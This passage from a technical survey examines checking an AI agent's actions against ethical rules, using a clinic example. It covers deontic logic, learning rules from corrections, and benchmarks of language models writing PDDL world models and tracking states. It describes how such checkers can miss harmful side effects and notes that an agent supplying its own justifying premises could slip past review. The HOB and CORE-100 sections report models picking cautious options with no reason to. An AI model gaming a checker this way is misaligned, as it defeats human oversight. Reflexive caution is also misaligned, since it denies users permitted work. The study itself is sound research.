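β3:  refused_in_advance(r, x)   →  withhold(r, x)
```

β3 conflicts with β2, and there is no priority between them, so GRACE's moral module would permit both sending and withholding. If β3 outranks β2, a doctor may give her a drug that she is allergic to. If β2 outranks β3, her new address goes to her husband's workplace. Either ranking will be wrong in some cases, because the right choice depends on how much the doctor needs the record and how dangerous the husband is.

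Some systems compare amounts instead of using a fixed order. GenEth, which Dennis and Fisher include in their survey, learns from professional ethicists' judgements. It compares two options by the differences between their scores on features such as privacy and patient safety. This is more flexible, but somebody has to supply the scores, and it's hard to see how a checker would get a reliable score for the danger from the husband. The best response is probably to tell the doctor about the allergies and withhold everything else. No ranking of β1, β2 and β3 can produce this response, because the model's `send` action applies to whole records.

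Other exceptions cancel a reason instead of outweighing it. Farjami, Redondi and Valentino (2026), in *Logic-Parametric Neuro-Symbolic NLI*, give the example of a patient who refuses a simple, life-saving treatment while severely confused by a high fever. A refusal is normally a reason not to treat someone, but this one doesn't express the patient's autonomous choice, so it carries no weight. They call the reason "undercut". If Ms Lindqvist wrote her letter in such a state, β3 shouldn't apply at all, even when the only reason for sending the record is weak. Representing this requires an extra condition in β3 or a rule that switches it off, and either one needs a fluent for whether a person was competent when they wrote something.

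Defaults therefore make exceptions easy to add, as they do for the preconditions of `restore`, but they don't help anyone identify which exceptions are needed. A missing exception also won't trigger an error message, because the software can't distinguish a wrongly withheld record from a rightly withheld one.

### Correcting one case at a time

Jahn and colleagues think it infeasible to write an exhaustive set of rules for a setting like therapy, so GRACE relies on correction by a moral advisor. The advisor's feedback consists of the action the agent took, the type of action it should have taken and the reason. If the clinic's agent had withheld the record from the emergency doctor, the advisor could reply that the agent should have sent it because an unconscious patient needed care. The moral module would then add β2 and rank it above every rule that applied in that case.

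Lisa Dargasz, one of GRACE's designers, describes an earlier version for reinforcement learning in *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025). In that version, a "moral judge" can also reverse the order of two rules the agent already has. People naturally give reasons when they correct each other, so this feedback is fairly easy to provide. Anyone can read the new rule and object to it.

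The drawback is that each correction comes after a mistake. TherapAI learns to report a risk of self-harm only after it has failed to act for a patient in danger. Mistakes like this harm no one in a simulation, but a clinic can't take back a record once it has sent it. The advisor also has to notice the mistake, which is unlikely if the agent's log shows only a routine message to a husband with a valid consent form.

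A correction can also generalise too far. Suppose the clinic has another rule that protects psychiatric notes, and that this rule also applied when the agent withheld the record from the emergency doctor. The update then ranks β2 above both rules. From then on, the checker will release the psychiatric notes of any unconscious patient whose record a doctor needs, although the advisor was thinking only about consent. Jahn and colleagues acknowledge that the quality of the rules depends on the quality of the feedback.

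The clinic could reduce both problems by testing the agent on invented cases before it handles real records. It would rerun those cases after every correction to confirm that the checker still sends an allergy list to an emergency doctor and still withholds psychiatric notes from an insurer. Dennis and Fisher similarly suggest that a system that learns its users' values could recheck its rules against standard scenarios and flag any conflict. *Formal Raising* (2026) takes a related approach, applying ethical verification throughout an AI system's development, with configurable priorities and explanations of how it resolves conflicts. Tests like the clinic's show when a correction has changed a verdict that was right, but only in situations that someone thought to include.

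### Choosing a logic

The designers must also choose a logic in which to state the rules, and this can change the verdict. Deontic logics are logics of obligation and permission. In a standard one called KD, O*p* means that *p* is obligatory, and *p* is permitted when its opposite isn't obligatory. KD has the axiom that whatever is obligatory is permitted:

```
O p  →  ¬O ¬p
```

Suppose an author writes the duty of confidentiality as O¬send and the duty to help in an emergency as O send. By KD's axiom, O send implies that ¬send isn't obligatory, which contradicts the duty of confidentiality. Anything follows from a contradiction, including permission to delete every folder, so an author who uses KD must resolve such conflicts before writing the obligations down.

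Conditional deontic logics avoid this particular contradiction. Write O(*q*/*p*) for "if *p*, then *q* is obligatory". In one common version, this is true when *q* holds in the morally best situations in which *p* holds. The two duties are now compatible:

```
O(¬send / no_consent)
O(send / no_consent ∧ emergency)
```

But neither of them settles what to do in an emergency when the patient has also refused in advance, because the best situations of that narrower kind may be different. If the checker looks for an obligation conditional on all the facts in its state, it will reach no verdict once the refusal is included, whereas the defaults β1 and β2 will still recommend `send`. Reaching no verdict seems safer here, but the checker would also reach none if the state included the colour of the doctor's coat, unless the author added a premise that the colour makes no difference. The author must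 therefore specify the irrelevant facts when using this kind of conditional logic, and the relevant ones when using defaults.

Farjami and colleagues measured how the choice of logic affects arguments that a language model formalises. They wrote or adapted 103 short cases, each with premises, a conclusion and an explanation in ordinary English. Of these, 47 were about bioethics, and the rest covered classical logic, common sense, default reasoning, and necessity and obligation. GPT-4o or DeepSeek-V1 translated each case into one of four logics, and a theorem prover called Isabelle tried to derive the conclusion. If it failed, the language model saw the failed step and revised the explanation, up to three times. These are the percentages of cases in which the prover eventually accepted the argument:

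| Logic | All cases, GPT-4o | All cases, DeepSeek-V1 | Bioethics, GPT-4o | Bioethics, DeepSeek-V1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-order logic | 39.8 | 42.7 | 12.8 | 14.9 |
| KD | 77.7 | 76.7 | 76.6 | 68.1 |
| DDLE, a conditional logic | 51.5 | 60.2 | 38.3 | 53.2 |
| DDL_CJ, a richer conditional logic | 74.8 | 61.2 | 83.0 | 66.0 |

First-order logic has no built-in notion of obligation, so the model must add even the principle that obligatory actions are permitted. In bioethics, DDL_CJ did much better than first-order logic with both GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V1. On the ten common-sense cases it did worse, succeeding in 50% with GPT-4o and 40% with DeepSeek-V1, against 80% and 90% for first-order logic, though ten cases are too few for a precise comparison. DDL_CJ is the richer logic, but it is also harder to write. DeepSeek-V1 made syntax errors in 19.4% of cases with DDL_CJ and 3.9% with first-order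 logic. Both models are old, so newer ones would presumably make fewer such errors.

The proof for the case of the feverish patient succeeded only in DDL_CJ, where the model could write each reason as a conditional obligation. The model also added a premise that the obligation to provide life-saving treatment takes precedence when a refusal isn't autonomous. With that premise, the prover could derive that the doctor ought to treat the patient.

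The language models were given each conclusion in advance and had to find premises from which it follows, so these percentages don't measure how often they reached the right moral verdict. The researchers make no claim about how anyone should decide the cases. In the feverish patient's case, the added premise comes close to restating the conclusion. Finding such premises helps make an argument explicit, but letting an agent justify its own actions this way would be risky. Asked to justify sending Ms Lindqvist's record to her husband, a model could add the premise that a signed consent form takes precedence over everything else in her file. The prover would accept this premise as long as it was consistent with the others, even though a person who read it could reject it.

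## How accurately language models write action models

A person reading a world model can reject a bad line in it, just as they can reject a bad moral premise. In the clinic, staff might notice that the entry for `delete` ignores charts that link into the deleted folder. How much they would have to correct depends on how often language models get such entries wrong, which several groups have measured.

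### The task and how to score it

PDDL splits a world model into two files. The domain file defines the predicates used to state facts, such as `exists(folder)`, and each action's parameters, preconditions and effects. The problem file lists the objects, the initial state and, if a planner will use it, a goal. In their survey *LLMs as Planning Modelers*, Tantakoun, Zhu and Muise (2025) count 30 papers on writing problem files, 15 on domain files and 15 on both, and they consider domain files harder to write. Domain files also matter more for the clinic, because a folder missing from the problem file affects one request, while a bad entry for `delete` affects every deletion until somebody finds it.

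Researchers ask four questions about what a language model has written:

- Does it parse, meaning that it is well-formed PDDL?
- Is it solvable, meaning that a planner can find some plan that reaches the goal?
- Does it match a reference model that people wrote?
- Do plans made from it work in the true environment, which is usually a simulator?

Few models match a reference exactly, so many studies give partial credit with an F1 score:

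```
precision  =  correct items written / all items written
coverage   =  correct items written / all items in the reference
F1         =  2 × precision × coverage / (precision + coverage)
```

Parsing and solvability show very little about safety. An entry for `delete` that lists no harmful effects would pass both tests. A working plan is better evidence, but it doesn't show that the action model includes side effects. If the goal is to free disk space and the planner proposes `delete(F)`, the simulator deletes folder F and the plan counts as a success, even if F held a patient's only allergy list and the action model has no record of that. Side effects lower the score only if they stop a later step or undo the goal.

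A planner also needs just one good route through the model, while a checker has to be right about whatever the agent proposes:

```
working plan:  the one plan that the planner found reaches its goal in the real environment

safe check:    for every state s and every action a that the agent might propose,
               if the model's result(s, a) satisfies the rules, then so does the real result
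```

The comparison with a reference comes closest to testing the second condition, provided that the reference contains the side effects and the score doesn't average them away. In *An Extensive Evaluation of PDDL Capabilities in Off-the-Shelf LLMs*, Vyas, Graux and colleagues (2025) score each action by how far its preconditions and effects agree with the reference:

```
similarity  =  1 − (items in only one of the two versions) / (items in either version)
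```

If the reference has four preconditions and six effects, and the language model leaves out one effect, the similarity is 1 − 1/10 = 0.9. The score would be this high even if the missing effect were the one that makes an allergy list unreadable. A better score for the clinic would count only the fluents that Rules A and B depend on. None of the studies below uses such a score, because none checks actions against ethical rules.

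### An old figure about problem files

*Planetarium*, a benchmark by Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues (2024), gives language models a finished PDDL domain file and asks them to write the problem file. Only 24.8% to 34.2% of the PDDL they wrote was semantically correct. Dantas and colleagues, who call specification the bottleneck for verifying agents, treat these figures as evidence about preconditions and effects. But the figures don't measure how well models write either one, because both are in the domain file.

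The problems involved stacking blocks, carrying balls between rooms and painting floor tiles. The same goal can be written correctly in many ways, so the researchers couldn't just compare text. Their program turns each file into a graph of objects and facts and adds any fact that must be true whenever the stated goal is. Then it tests whether the two graphs are the same apart from the names of the objects. For example, if folder F were the only place that could hold an allergy list, the goals "the list is readable" and "the list is readable and F exists" would count as equivalent.

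GPT-4o's files parsed in 96.1% of cases and were solvable in 94.4%, but only 24.8% were equivalent to the reference. About 70% of its files therefore described a problem that a planner could solve but that didn't match the intended one. Gemma 2 27B, a smaller open model, reached 34.2% after training on examples from the benchmark. Some of the errors were fairly superficial. For example, the models repeatedly declared types for objects in domains that have no types, and accuracy rose considerably when the researchers ignored this error. The researchers suspect that the models were reproducing other versions of these well-known domains from their training data.

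Vyas and colleagues ran 20 models on about 13,000 of the same problems, and the best, Llama 3.1 405B, reached about 32%. They also gave the models the predicates and a description of each action, and asked them to write the action entries. Most models wrote entries that parsed and fitted the domain, but noticeably fewer entries matched the reference. All the Llama models did badly on this task, partly because they wrote ":preconditions" where PDDL requires ":precondition". These results are a reason not to trust a file just because it parses, but all of the models date from 2024 or earlier, so the results are weak evidence of what a current extractor would get wrong.

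### Translating goals into a fixed vocabulary

Language models do much better when they only have to translate a goal into a vocabulary that an expert has already written. For *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL*, Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood (2026) collected 90 goals from employees of their company, which uses planning to test video games. More than half of the goals came from people who had never written PDDL and had not seen the domain files. Six models from 2025, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4, handled 92% to 96% of the goals correctly.

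Balyo and colleagues left out the initial state and had a PDDL expert review answers that differed from the reference and accept the correct ones, so the figures of 25% and 95% don't show that accuracy rose that much in a year. But the result is encouraging for a clinic that fixes its predicates in advance and uses the language model only to fill them in.

Half of the goals, 45 in all, could not be expressed in the vocabulary supplied, and the correct response was to say so. Each model instead wrote a formal goal for two to four of them, an error rate of 4% to 9%. The models made many more of these errors with an earlier prompt, before the researchers added a list of reasons why a goal might be inexpressible.

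Suppose Ms Lindqvist writes a letter saying that nobody may learn where she lives, and the clinic's model has no fluent for addresses. An extractor that always produces an output might record this as a withdrawal of all consent, or as nothing. If it instead reports that the vocabulary can't express her request, someone can read the letter. The test was easier than this in one respect, because the prompt included the question of whether the vocabulary was adequate.

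### Preconditions and effects from scratch

*Agent2World*, by Hu, Xia and colleagues (2025), is a system that writes whole domain files. One language model searches the web for background knowledge that the description leaves out, and another writes the world model. Two more test it, one by writing unit tests and the other by trying to carry out tasks in it, and the writer then makes repairs. Hu and colleagues evaluated the system on Text2World, a set of 103 domains with descriptions in ordinary language. These are the results with GPT-4.1-mini, a small model from 2025, with F1 as a percentage:

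| Method | Files that run | Predicates | Preconditions | Effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt, no tools | 45.5 | 45.0 | 33.9 | 34.9 |
| Repairs guided by a validator | 78.2 | 73.4 | 49.3 | 53.3 |
| Agent2World | 93.1 | 87.2 | 63.7 | 68.2 |

Agent2World is clearly the best method, but its preconditions and effects are much less accurate than its predicates. The language model usually chose the right predicates but made mistakes about what the actions require and do.

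The improvement may also be smaller than it looks. A file that doesn't run apparently scores zero on every part, since methods whose files never ran have zeros throughout. Dividing the precondition scores by the share of files that ran gives about 74% for a single attempt and 68% for Agent2World. This comparison is unfair to Agent2World, because the additional files it got to run are probably for harder domains, but it suggests that most of the gain came from getting more files to run. Similarly, when Hu and colleagues trained a small Llama model on records of successful repairs, the share of its files that ran rose from 27.7% to 44.6%, while its precondition score rose only from 16.4 to 17.4.

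The researchers also checked the errors by hand. Early drafts mostly had errors of form, such as the wrong number of arguments. After several rounds of repair, most of the remaining errors were in the dynamics, or what happens when somebody acts. These are the errors that matter for a checker, and a parser can't find them.

In another of their benchmarks, the task is to write small text games in Python. With Agent2World, about 90% of the games ran and every game contained the critical objects, but GPT-4o graded them only 0.48 out of 1 for agreement with physical common sense. A single attempt without tools scored 0.07 on the same measure. Hu and colleagues attribute much of the difference to the web search, which seems plausible because game descriptions rarely state ordinary physical facts.

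### Plans that work

More recent systems can write both PDDL files well enough to solve most puzzles. *PDDLCoder*, by Laule, Hauswirth and colleagues (2026), lets a language model work on PDDL much as a coding agent works on a program. The model writes the files, runs a syntax checker and a planner, looks at the resulting plan and edits the files, for up to 50 steps.

The researchers built a benchmark of 711 problems in 23 domains and kept 106 problems from four domains for the test. The language model receives a general description, the names of the actions and their essential parameters, the objects, the initial state and the goal. It has to work out the predicates, preconditions and effects. The planner's plan then runs in a simulator, and the system succeeds if every action is possible and the goal holds at the end. All the methods below used the same language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash:

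| Method | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| PDDLCoder | 89.6% |
| Language model plans directly, reasoning step by step | 74.5% |
| Language model plans directly and corrects itself (ISR-LLM) | 69.8% |
| Earlier PDDL writer (NL2Plan) | 45.3% |
| Earlier PDDL writer (VML_PDDL) | 34.9% |

The researchers adapted the earlier methods to the benchmark and ran each setup once, so small differences mean little. But the gap between PDDLCoder and the earlier methods that write PDDL is very large. The choice of language model also matters. PDDLCoder solved 61% of the problems with Gemma 4 31B and none with Llama 4 Scout.

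One of the test domains, Ring and Peg, was new, so the language model could not have memorised a solution. A robot arm has to sort coloured rings onto matching pegs, and several rings can sit on the same peg. The description doesn't mention that the arm can't remove a ring while another is on top of it, and the language model often left out this precondition. PDDLCoder has a reviewer, a second call to a language model that reads the plan and the ordinary-language description but not the PDDL. The reviewer can flag that the plan pulls a ring from under another, and the language model writing the PDDL can then add the missing precondition. PDDLCoder solved 28 of the 30 Ring and Peg problems with the reviewer and 12 without it.

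This is good evidence that a language model can find an unstated precondition when given a concrete plan that violates it. The clinic could use the same method by having a second model review sample plans for `restore` and `delete`. But the reviewer sees only the plans that the planner happens to produce, and it looks for reasons they would fail, so it has no reason to object to a plan that works but also destroys something the goal doesn't mention. Laule and colleagues don't claim that their PDDL is equivalent to the true model.

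### Games, dilemmas and country names

Djaffal and colleagues directly examined the structure of the world models. Their 44 scenarios are 10 toy environments, 9 games, 11 situations with conflicting interests and 14 in which cultural norms matter. They used the toy environments, which have hand-written models, to test the scoring. For the other 34 scenarios, they analysed 410 first attempts by five language models.

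The language models wrote stochastic games instead of PDDL. A stochastic game specifies the players, the states, each player's actions, the probability of each next state and what each player observes. To score the nine simple games, the researchers matched up the names in the generated model and the reference, then compared how the two behaved over three steps. Of 135 attempts, 134 ran but only 28 matched the reference exactly, and the mean F1 was 0.366.

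| Language model | Games: coverage | Games: precision | Games: exact matches out of 27 | Open situations: coverage | Open situations: precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.56 | 0.49 | 8 | 0.21 | 0.77 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.53 | 0.45 | 9 | 0.30 | 0.82 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.43 | 0.41 | 6 | 0.35 | 0.86 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.33 | 0.27 | 4 | 0.38 | 0.82 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.31 | 0.14 | 1 | 0.72 | 0.45 |

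In the games, every language model had higher coverage than precision, so their main error was adding structure. In one attempt at a game with two possible bids, Claude Opus 5 invented bids from 0 to 3, although the scenario ruled out invented amounts, and produced a model with 101 states.

Much of the added structure is probably harmless, though. Llama 3.3 is the oldest of the five models and has the most exact matches, but it is unlikely to understand simple games better than Claude Opus 5. More likely, it wrote short action models that resembled the compact references. In the toy environments, one hand-written action model scored only 0.68 because it branched more finely than its reference, which supports this reading. An F1 of 0.366 therefore doesn't mean that 63% of the content was wrong.

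The open situations involve problems such as scarce resources or unclear authority. The researchers compared each action model with a list of expected features, so the scores aren't comparable with those for the games. Four of the five language models had high precision but low coverage, because they left out expected structure. Claude Opus 5 again added more than the others, and here it also covered far more of the expected features.

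All of the action models that GPT-5.6 Sol wrote for the open situations ran, but in a comparison with one model per situation, only one of the 11 gave any player a choice between actions. A checker would be no use on the other ten, because no player had an alternative, not even the option of doing nothing.

For the cultural scenarios, the researchers wrote one prompt that named the country and one that didn't. Naming the country lowered the structural score for three of the four language models measured in both conditions. The largest drop was Qwen's, from 0.69 to 0.54. In one scenario, an office robot receives an anonymous complaint about a manager, with no evidence. When the prompt set this in India, the robot in Llama's action model went from analysing the evidence to taking action in two steps. With a Native American setting in the United States, the same complaint led to a chain of 16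 states. If an extractor's action models for clinics also varied with the location named in the prompt, two clinics with identical software and rules could end up with different checks.

Some of these differences may be due to chance, because there was only one output per condition. Outputs varied even in the games, where the researchers repeated identical prompts at the setting meant to minimise randomness. Only 4 of the 45 combinations of language model and game matched the reference all three times. Djaffal and colleagues don't call the country differences bias, because nobody has yet judged whether the scenarios justify them.

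The study also included an automated checklist of things a model should contain or avoid. All 135 game attempts passed, even the one with the invented bids. In the cultural scenarios, naming the country changed each language model's average checklist score by less than 0.02. A clinic that tested its world model only with such a checklist would probably miss the same kinds of difference.

The study is small, its comparison of games stops after three steps, and people have not yet checked the semantic scores. The researchers also disabled the language models' reasoning for the games, so a current model that reasons before answering may well do better. The contrast between validity and structure is still convincing because it appears in all five models.

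### Which errors belong to the old problems

Many of these errors are ordinary mistranslations. For example, the language model adds extra bids that the description excludes, or declares types in a domain that has none. Explaining these errors doesn't require a theory of action, and a second reader who has the description can find them.

Some mistranslations may be hard to correct, however, because they come from a language model's learned associations. In *Code over Words*, Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026) tested this with *Baba Is You*, a puzzle game in which players can rewrite rules, so that lava becomes safe or the player becomes a wall. They compared the probabilities a language model gives to the word that follows from the current rule and the word that fits the usual association. For Llama 3 70B, the usual word was more probable by 0.18 when the rule was in ordinary language, but the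 correct word was more probable by 0.29 when the rule was in code. In ordinary language, the larger Llama model also leaned more towards the usual word than the smaller one did. These models are old, but the clinic could easily guard against the effect by giving the extractor a tool's code as well as its manual when the tool behaves unusually, for example if its `archive` tool erases the original folder and most such tools keep it.

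Frame errors hardly arise in PDDL, which has inertia built in. LLM+AL, a system by Ishay and Lee that Tantakoun and colleagues include in their survey, has the language model write in an action language called BC+ instead. There the author declares which fluents persist by default and can state indirect effects as general laws. In simplified notation, part of the clinic's model might be:

```
inertial exists(folder), readable(list)
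delete(folder) causes not exists(folder)
not readable(list) if links_to(list, folder) and not exists(folder)
```

A language model could still make a frame error here by forgetting to declare a fluent inertial, but it would be omitting one word rather than hundreds of axioms. The third line is harder to get right, because the language model has to supply the fact that charts can link into folders. Someone may still have to correct the result, and Tantakoun and colleagues report that language models repair syntax errors more reliably than errors of meaning.

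A ramification error would also occur in the third line, but the benchmarks give little evidence of how common such errors are. Text2World's score for effects doesn't separate direct effects from indirect ones. In the usual PDDL version of the block-stacking domain, for example, lifting a block makes the one underneath clear, and the action's definition lists this like any other effect. An F1 of 68 shows that GPT-4.1-mini got many effects wrong, but not whether it tended to miss the indirect ones. The omissions in the open situations are closer to the relevance problem, since the language models had to decide which people and options belonged in the model.

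The missing condition in Ring and Peg is a mild qualification error, because a simulator has a finite list of preconditions that its author has already written down. A language model can get a perfect score by finding them all. The clinic's `restore` has no such complete list. If the reference contains one precondition, that the folder is in the backup, an extractor that writes only that one gets a perfect score. An extractor that also requires enough free disk space scores lower, because the extra condition counts as an error.

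## How accurately language models track states and notice unstated conditions

Even with an accurate entry for `delete`, the checker can reach the right verdict only if it applies that entry to an accurate state. While the agent works, the extractor has to keep that state current and notice conditions that no email or policy mentions. The checker can do some of the updating itself, since it predicts the effects of every tool call it permits. But staff also move and merge folders by hand, and if the only record of this is a chain of emails, a language model has to work out from those emails where everything is now.

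### Following a sequence of actions

In *ActionReasoningBench*, Handa, Dolin and colleagues (2024) tested how well language models track states in eight domains from planning competitions, such as stacking blocks and moving crates between depots. They described a starting state and up to 19 actions in ordinary English, then asked about the result. A symbolic solver supplied the correct answers.

When GPT-4o answered in its own words, it was right about the properties of a single object 88% of the time after one action, 82% after ten and 67% after 19. It was much worse at judging which actions were possible, with scores between 27% and 42%.

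As the sequence of actions grew longer, GPT-4o and two Llama models got worse at reporting properties that never change in these domains, such as a connection between two locations, but stayed about as good at reporting the actions' direct effects. They also did about 12% worse on questions about what is false than on questions about what is true. This gap matters for Rule B, which depends on a patient not having withdrawn consent.

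To test indirect effects, the researchers added dependencies that the action descriptions don't mention. For example, a block is clear if nothing is on it, and stable if it is clear and on the table, so lifting a block off one that sits on the table makes the lower block stable. When the models had to write out their answers, GPT-4o got none right, and OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, got 18.4%. The reported standard errors imply that this was 7 answers out of 38. GPT-4o's zero probably understates its ability, because an answer that omitted any affected fluent counted as wrong. On true-or-false versions, GPT-4o scored 81% after one action and 57% after either 10 or 19 actions, where guessing would give 50%.

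### One action per call

The newer scores in Wu and Liu (2025), in *ProRAC*, come from a method that works through the actions one at a time:

1. A language model extracts the starting state, the list of actions and the question.
2. For each action, a fresh call supplies the current state, the action and a description of the domain in ordinary English. The model checks whether the preconditions hold and then writes out the new state of every object.
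3. A last call compares the final state with the question.

Wu and Liu use no symbolic solver because they wanted to avoid translating problems into a formal language, which requires expertise and which language models often get wrong. A person still has to write the domain description and some worked examples.

They tested the method on seven of the ActionReasoningBench domains. They also found labelling errors in that benchmark and corrected the ones they could identify, but they couldn't check every question, so their scores aren't directly comparable with the 2024 ones. These are the averages of the seven domain scores, as percentages:

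| Question | GPT-4o, asked directly | GPT-4o with ProRAC | DeepSeek-V3, asked directly | DeepSeek-V3 with ProRAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the action possible? | 81 | 93 | 86 | 95 |
| What does the action change? | 78 | 95 | 79 | 97 |
| What is true of one object? | 84 | 95 | 85 | 95 |
| What is true of the whole state? | 76 | 84 | 75 | 84 |

On TRAC, an easier benchmark with blocks and at most five actions, ProRAC scored 100% on every task with every model. Results on the third benchmark, ACPBench, were more mixed. The models already did well there on most questions about single actions and their results. On true-or-false questions about whole plans, ProRAC left GPT-4o's average almost unchanged, while DeepSeek-V3's fell from 92% to 77%. ProRAC also did little for the smaller GPT-4o mini, whose average on questions about what an action changes went down.

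Scores on questions about the whole state improved least, and in one domain GPT-4o's score on them fell from 80% to 53%. The starting state in that domain lists every connection between locations, and Wu and Liu suspect that so much text made it hard for the model to pick out what mattered. The problem would be much worse in a clinic with thousands of folders if the model had to write out all of them after every action.

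Copying the state forward also lets mistakes accumulate. If a model rewrites the whole state correctly 99% of the time, and its errors are independent and never corrected, then after 19 actions the chance of a correct state is

```
0.99^19  ≈  0.83
```

Wu and Liu read the wrong answers and connected them with the classical problems. Some answers changed facts about objects the action didn't affect, or failed to change facts about objects it did, which Wu and Liu relate to the frame problem. Others left out an indirect effect. For example, after a block was moved from the top of another to the table, the answer listed the moved block as clear but not the block it had been on, which was now clear too. Others added preconditions that didn't exist, and so classed a possible action as impossible. GPT-4o mini made this last error the most. Wu and Liu don't say how often each error occurred.

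These mistakes are only loosely related to the classical frame and qualification problems. Each domain description already had a finite list of preconditions and effects, so the model did not have to state concisely what an action leaves unchanged or find conditions that no list contains. It made mistakes in applying the description, which a symbolic program given the same description in PDDL wouldn't make.

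For the clinic, this is a good reason to have the extractor only translate a sentence such as "I've binned the 2019 folder" into `delete(F)` and leave the rest to the checker. The extractor can still mistranslate the sentence, but it no longer has to keep track of every other folder.

### Frame axioms in a prompt

A language model that predicts in ordinary words has no built-in rule of inertia, which says that facts stay the same unless an action changes them. *Self-Evolving World Models for LLM Agent Planning* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system, WorldEvolver, that supplies some of this inertia as text. A language model predicts what an agent will observe after an action. The system then splits the prediction and the real observation into simple facts, such as "fridge 1 is open", and compares them. If they differ, another model call identifies facts that the model wrongly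 expected to change and writes a general rule, for instance that examining an object does not move it.

Later prompts list these rules under the heading "Frame Axioms and Persistence Rules", with an instruction not to predict any change the rules exclude. Each rule has a score that rises when later observations support it and falls when they contradict it. The system drops a rule from the prompt if its score reaches zero. The prompt can also include the five most similar past actions and what happened after each.

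The researchers tested this in two text simulators, a household (ALFWorld) and a school science lab (ScienceWorld). These are the percentages of predictions by Gemma 4 26B, a small open model, that matched the simulator's next message exactly:

| Added to the prompt | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.6 | 0.4 |
| Learned rules | 7.5 | 2.7 |
| Similar past actions | 47.2 | 34.7 |
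| Both | 52.9 | 51.6 |

The scores without help are low partly because a model can't guess a simulator's exact wording or the contents of a fridge it hasn't opened. Past examples supply much of that information. The rules alone add only 2 to 4 points, but adding them to the examples raises scores by another 6 points in ALFWorld and 17 in ScienceWorld. This gain isn't reliable across models. With Qwen3.5 9B, it was about 2 points in ALFWorld and 1 in ScienceWorld. With Gemma 4 31B, it was almost nothing in ALFWorld and 5 points in ScienceWorld.

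PDDL made frame axioms unnecessary, but they can be useful again when a language model predicts states, and the system has to learn them from mistakes. A learned rule, such as "moving an object never changes its colour", may be false in cases that haven't come up yet.

Persistence rules don't help when an action fails. In one case, the agent tried to take a soap bottle from a bin. The retrieved examples included a successful pickup, so the model predicted success, but in the simulator nothing happened. The same mistake in the clinic would add a folder to the state after a `restore` that failed. Zhang and colleagues describe this as missing a fine-grained condition on when an action can be executed, and often nobody has stated such conditions.

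### The car wash question

In February 2026, a question spread on social media about whether someone who wants to wash their car should walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. The four chat assistants in the original post all recommended walking, although the car has to be at the car wash. *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a follow-up test of 53 models in which only five answered correctly every time.

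A model that gives the wrong answer very probably knows that a car wash needs a car. In *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, Jo (2026) put the question to Claude Sonnet 4.5 twenty times, and it recommended walking every time. When Jo then asked how the car would get washed, the model corrected itself in 95% of cases. In a version of the test that told the model to act as an expert adviser, one response recommended walking there and then driving the car through the wash bay.

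Li and colleagues examined how the distance and the unstated condition combine. They took seven open-weight models, whose exact probabilities anyone can compute, and compared the probabilities of the answers "walk" and "drive":

```
s(d)  =  log p(walk)  −  log p(drive)        at distance d
```

A positive score favours walking. They varied the distance from 10 metres to 100 kilometres, and did the same for a trip to a coffee shop, where walking is sensible if the shop is near. If a model treated the car's presence as a strict requirement, its score for the car wash would be negative at every distance. If the requirement were only one more consideration, the car wash curve would look like the coffee shop curve moved down by some amount δ:

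```
strict requirement:      s_carwash(d) < 0                   for every d
one more consideration:  s_carwash(d) ≈ s_coffee(d) + δ     with δ < 0
```

All seven models fitted the second pattern, with correlations of 0.80 to 0.97 between the two curves. Qwen3 32B, for example, scored 8.4 for a coffee shop 10 metres away and 4.9 for a car wash at the same distance, so even for the car wash it gave "walk" more than a hundred times the probability of "drive". It switched to driving at 5 kilometres for coffee and at 2 kilometres for the car wash, so it would still have advised someone a kilometre from the car wash to walk there and leave the car at home.

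GPT-OSS-120B was the only one of the seven models to prefer driving to the car wash at 100 metres, and it preferred driving at every other distance too. But its curve had the same shape as the others. It only slightly preferred walking even to a coffee shop 10 metres away, so a small shift towards driving put its whole car wash curve below zero. In the researchers' larger tests, it was right less than half the time on other questions about things that must be present, which supports the view that it got the car wash question right for the wrong reason.

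These scores describe the model's answer before it has written any reasoning, and a model that reasons first may do better. They are still useful for comparison with a symbolic check. If the action entry for washing a car has the precondition that the car is at the car wash, the checker rejects a plan that leaves the car at home, whatever the distance. The checker enforces such preconditions more strictly than these models did in their answers, but only if somebody has written them down.

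### Which conditions models miss

Li and colleagues then built the Heuristic Override Benchmark (HOB) to see how widespread such errors are. It has 500 prompts, of which 142 are basic cases where an obvious cue, such as a short distance or a low price, conflicts with an unstated condition. Fourteen models answered these correctly 84% of the time on average. Conditions on what must be present, like the car, were the hardest for 12 of the 14 models, with an average of 61.5%. Averages for the other kinds of condition ranged from 82% to 93%.

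Accuracy also fell as the cue got stronger. On 19 scenarios that came in three versions, average accuracy was 84% with a weak cue, 76% with a medium one and 70% with a strong one. In the clinic, an urgent request might act as a strong cue, for example a message that says the backup will take only two minutes and leaves the reader to realise that the disk isn't attached.

HOB also has versions without the hidden condition, such as going to the car wash to buy a gift card. Most models did worse on these. They may have learned to favour the cautious option whether or not there was a reason for it, but HOB can't show whether this is the cause, because its paired prompts differ in many other ways. Only 4 of the 100 pairs that the researchers audited were close enough for a controlled comparison.

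### Caution and understanding

CORE-100 has 100 pairs designed for this comparison. In one pair, changing "couch" to "lamp" removes the unstated condition that the object is too heavy to carry. Five people judged each version. The researchers kept a pair only if at least four of them agreed on the best action in each version and the edit reversed that action. Ten models then chose between two options, seven times for each version.

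Call the option that the hidden condition requires the constrained option. Let p_A be the share of answers that choose it when the condition is active, and p_R the share that choose it after the edit has removed the condition. Selectivity is the difference between them:

```
S  =  p_A − p_R

Claude Opus 4.6:    1.00  − 0.18   =  0.82
DeepSeek V4 Pro:    0.99  − 0.12   =  0.87     (0.876 before rounding)
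human raters:       0.965 − 0.098  =  0.867
```

A model that always picks the constrained option has p_A = p_R = 1, so its selectivity is 0. It would get full marks on a test with only active conditions.

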